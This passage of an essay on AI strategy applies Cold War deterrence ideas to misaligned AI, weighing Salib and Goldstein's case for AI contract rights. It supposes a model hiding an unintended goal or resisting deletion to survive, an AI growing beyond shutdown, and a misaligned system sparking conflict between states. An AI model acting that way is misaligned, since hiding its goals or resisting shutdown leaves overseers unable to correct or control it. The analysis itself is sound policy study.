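The game also treats humans as one player, but a company might honour a contract that the next government cancels. Salib and Goldstein think the law can coordinate people better than goodwill, because judges and police usually enforce it. But they also reassure worried readers that if AIs did something terrible, people would probably override the AIs' rights. That precaution is sensible, but it gives an AI a reason to doubt that people would keep their promise.

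Their strongest answer is that small contracts require little trust. Each side can lose only one delivery or payment before it goes to court, and years of reliable dealing could build confidence. This works as long as the courts can make an AI obey. So contract rights may help in the period when AI systems are dangerous but still have something to gain from people. Nobody knows when that period would begin or how long it would last.

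### Which nuclear ideas still apply

Denial and resilience carry over best to AI because they don't require people to know what an AI wants. Schelling's concern with mutual fear is also useful, even to people who reject legal rights for AI. If developers delete every model that reveals an unintended goal, a model that wants to survive has as much reason to hide the goal as to resist. Developers could instead promise to store the model and study it. Keeping that promise would take few resources, though it might mean nothing to an AI that cared only about pursuing its goal.

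Punishment is much less well suited to deterring a misaligned AI. It might work on an AI that had earned property and expected to keep it by obeying the law, as Salib and Goldstein hope, but it would do little to deter one that expected its owner to replace it.

The superpowers' stable balance is a poor model for relations between humans and AIs, and following it would be dangerous. Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AIs might eventually deter each other as superpowers do. But the superpowers' balance relied on weapons that could survive an attack, and people could not shut down an AI that no attack could disable. Helping an AI become that secure would mean giving up control of it. The balance might not last long either, since an AI might improve quickly.

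Cold War strategists also assumed that weapons do what their owners order. They worried about accidents and disobedient officers, but a bomber that took off without permission still had a crew who might turn back. If governments use AI systems to watch, defend against and sabotage one another, a misaligned system could start a conflict that neither side wanted. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, some players suspected China and wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan, but the attacker was an AI that they could contain only with Chinese help.
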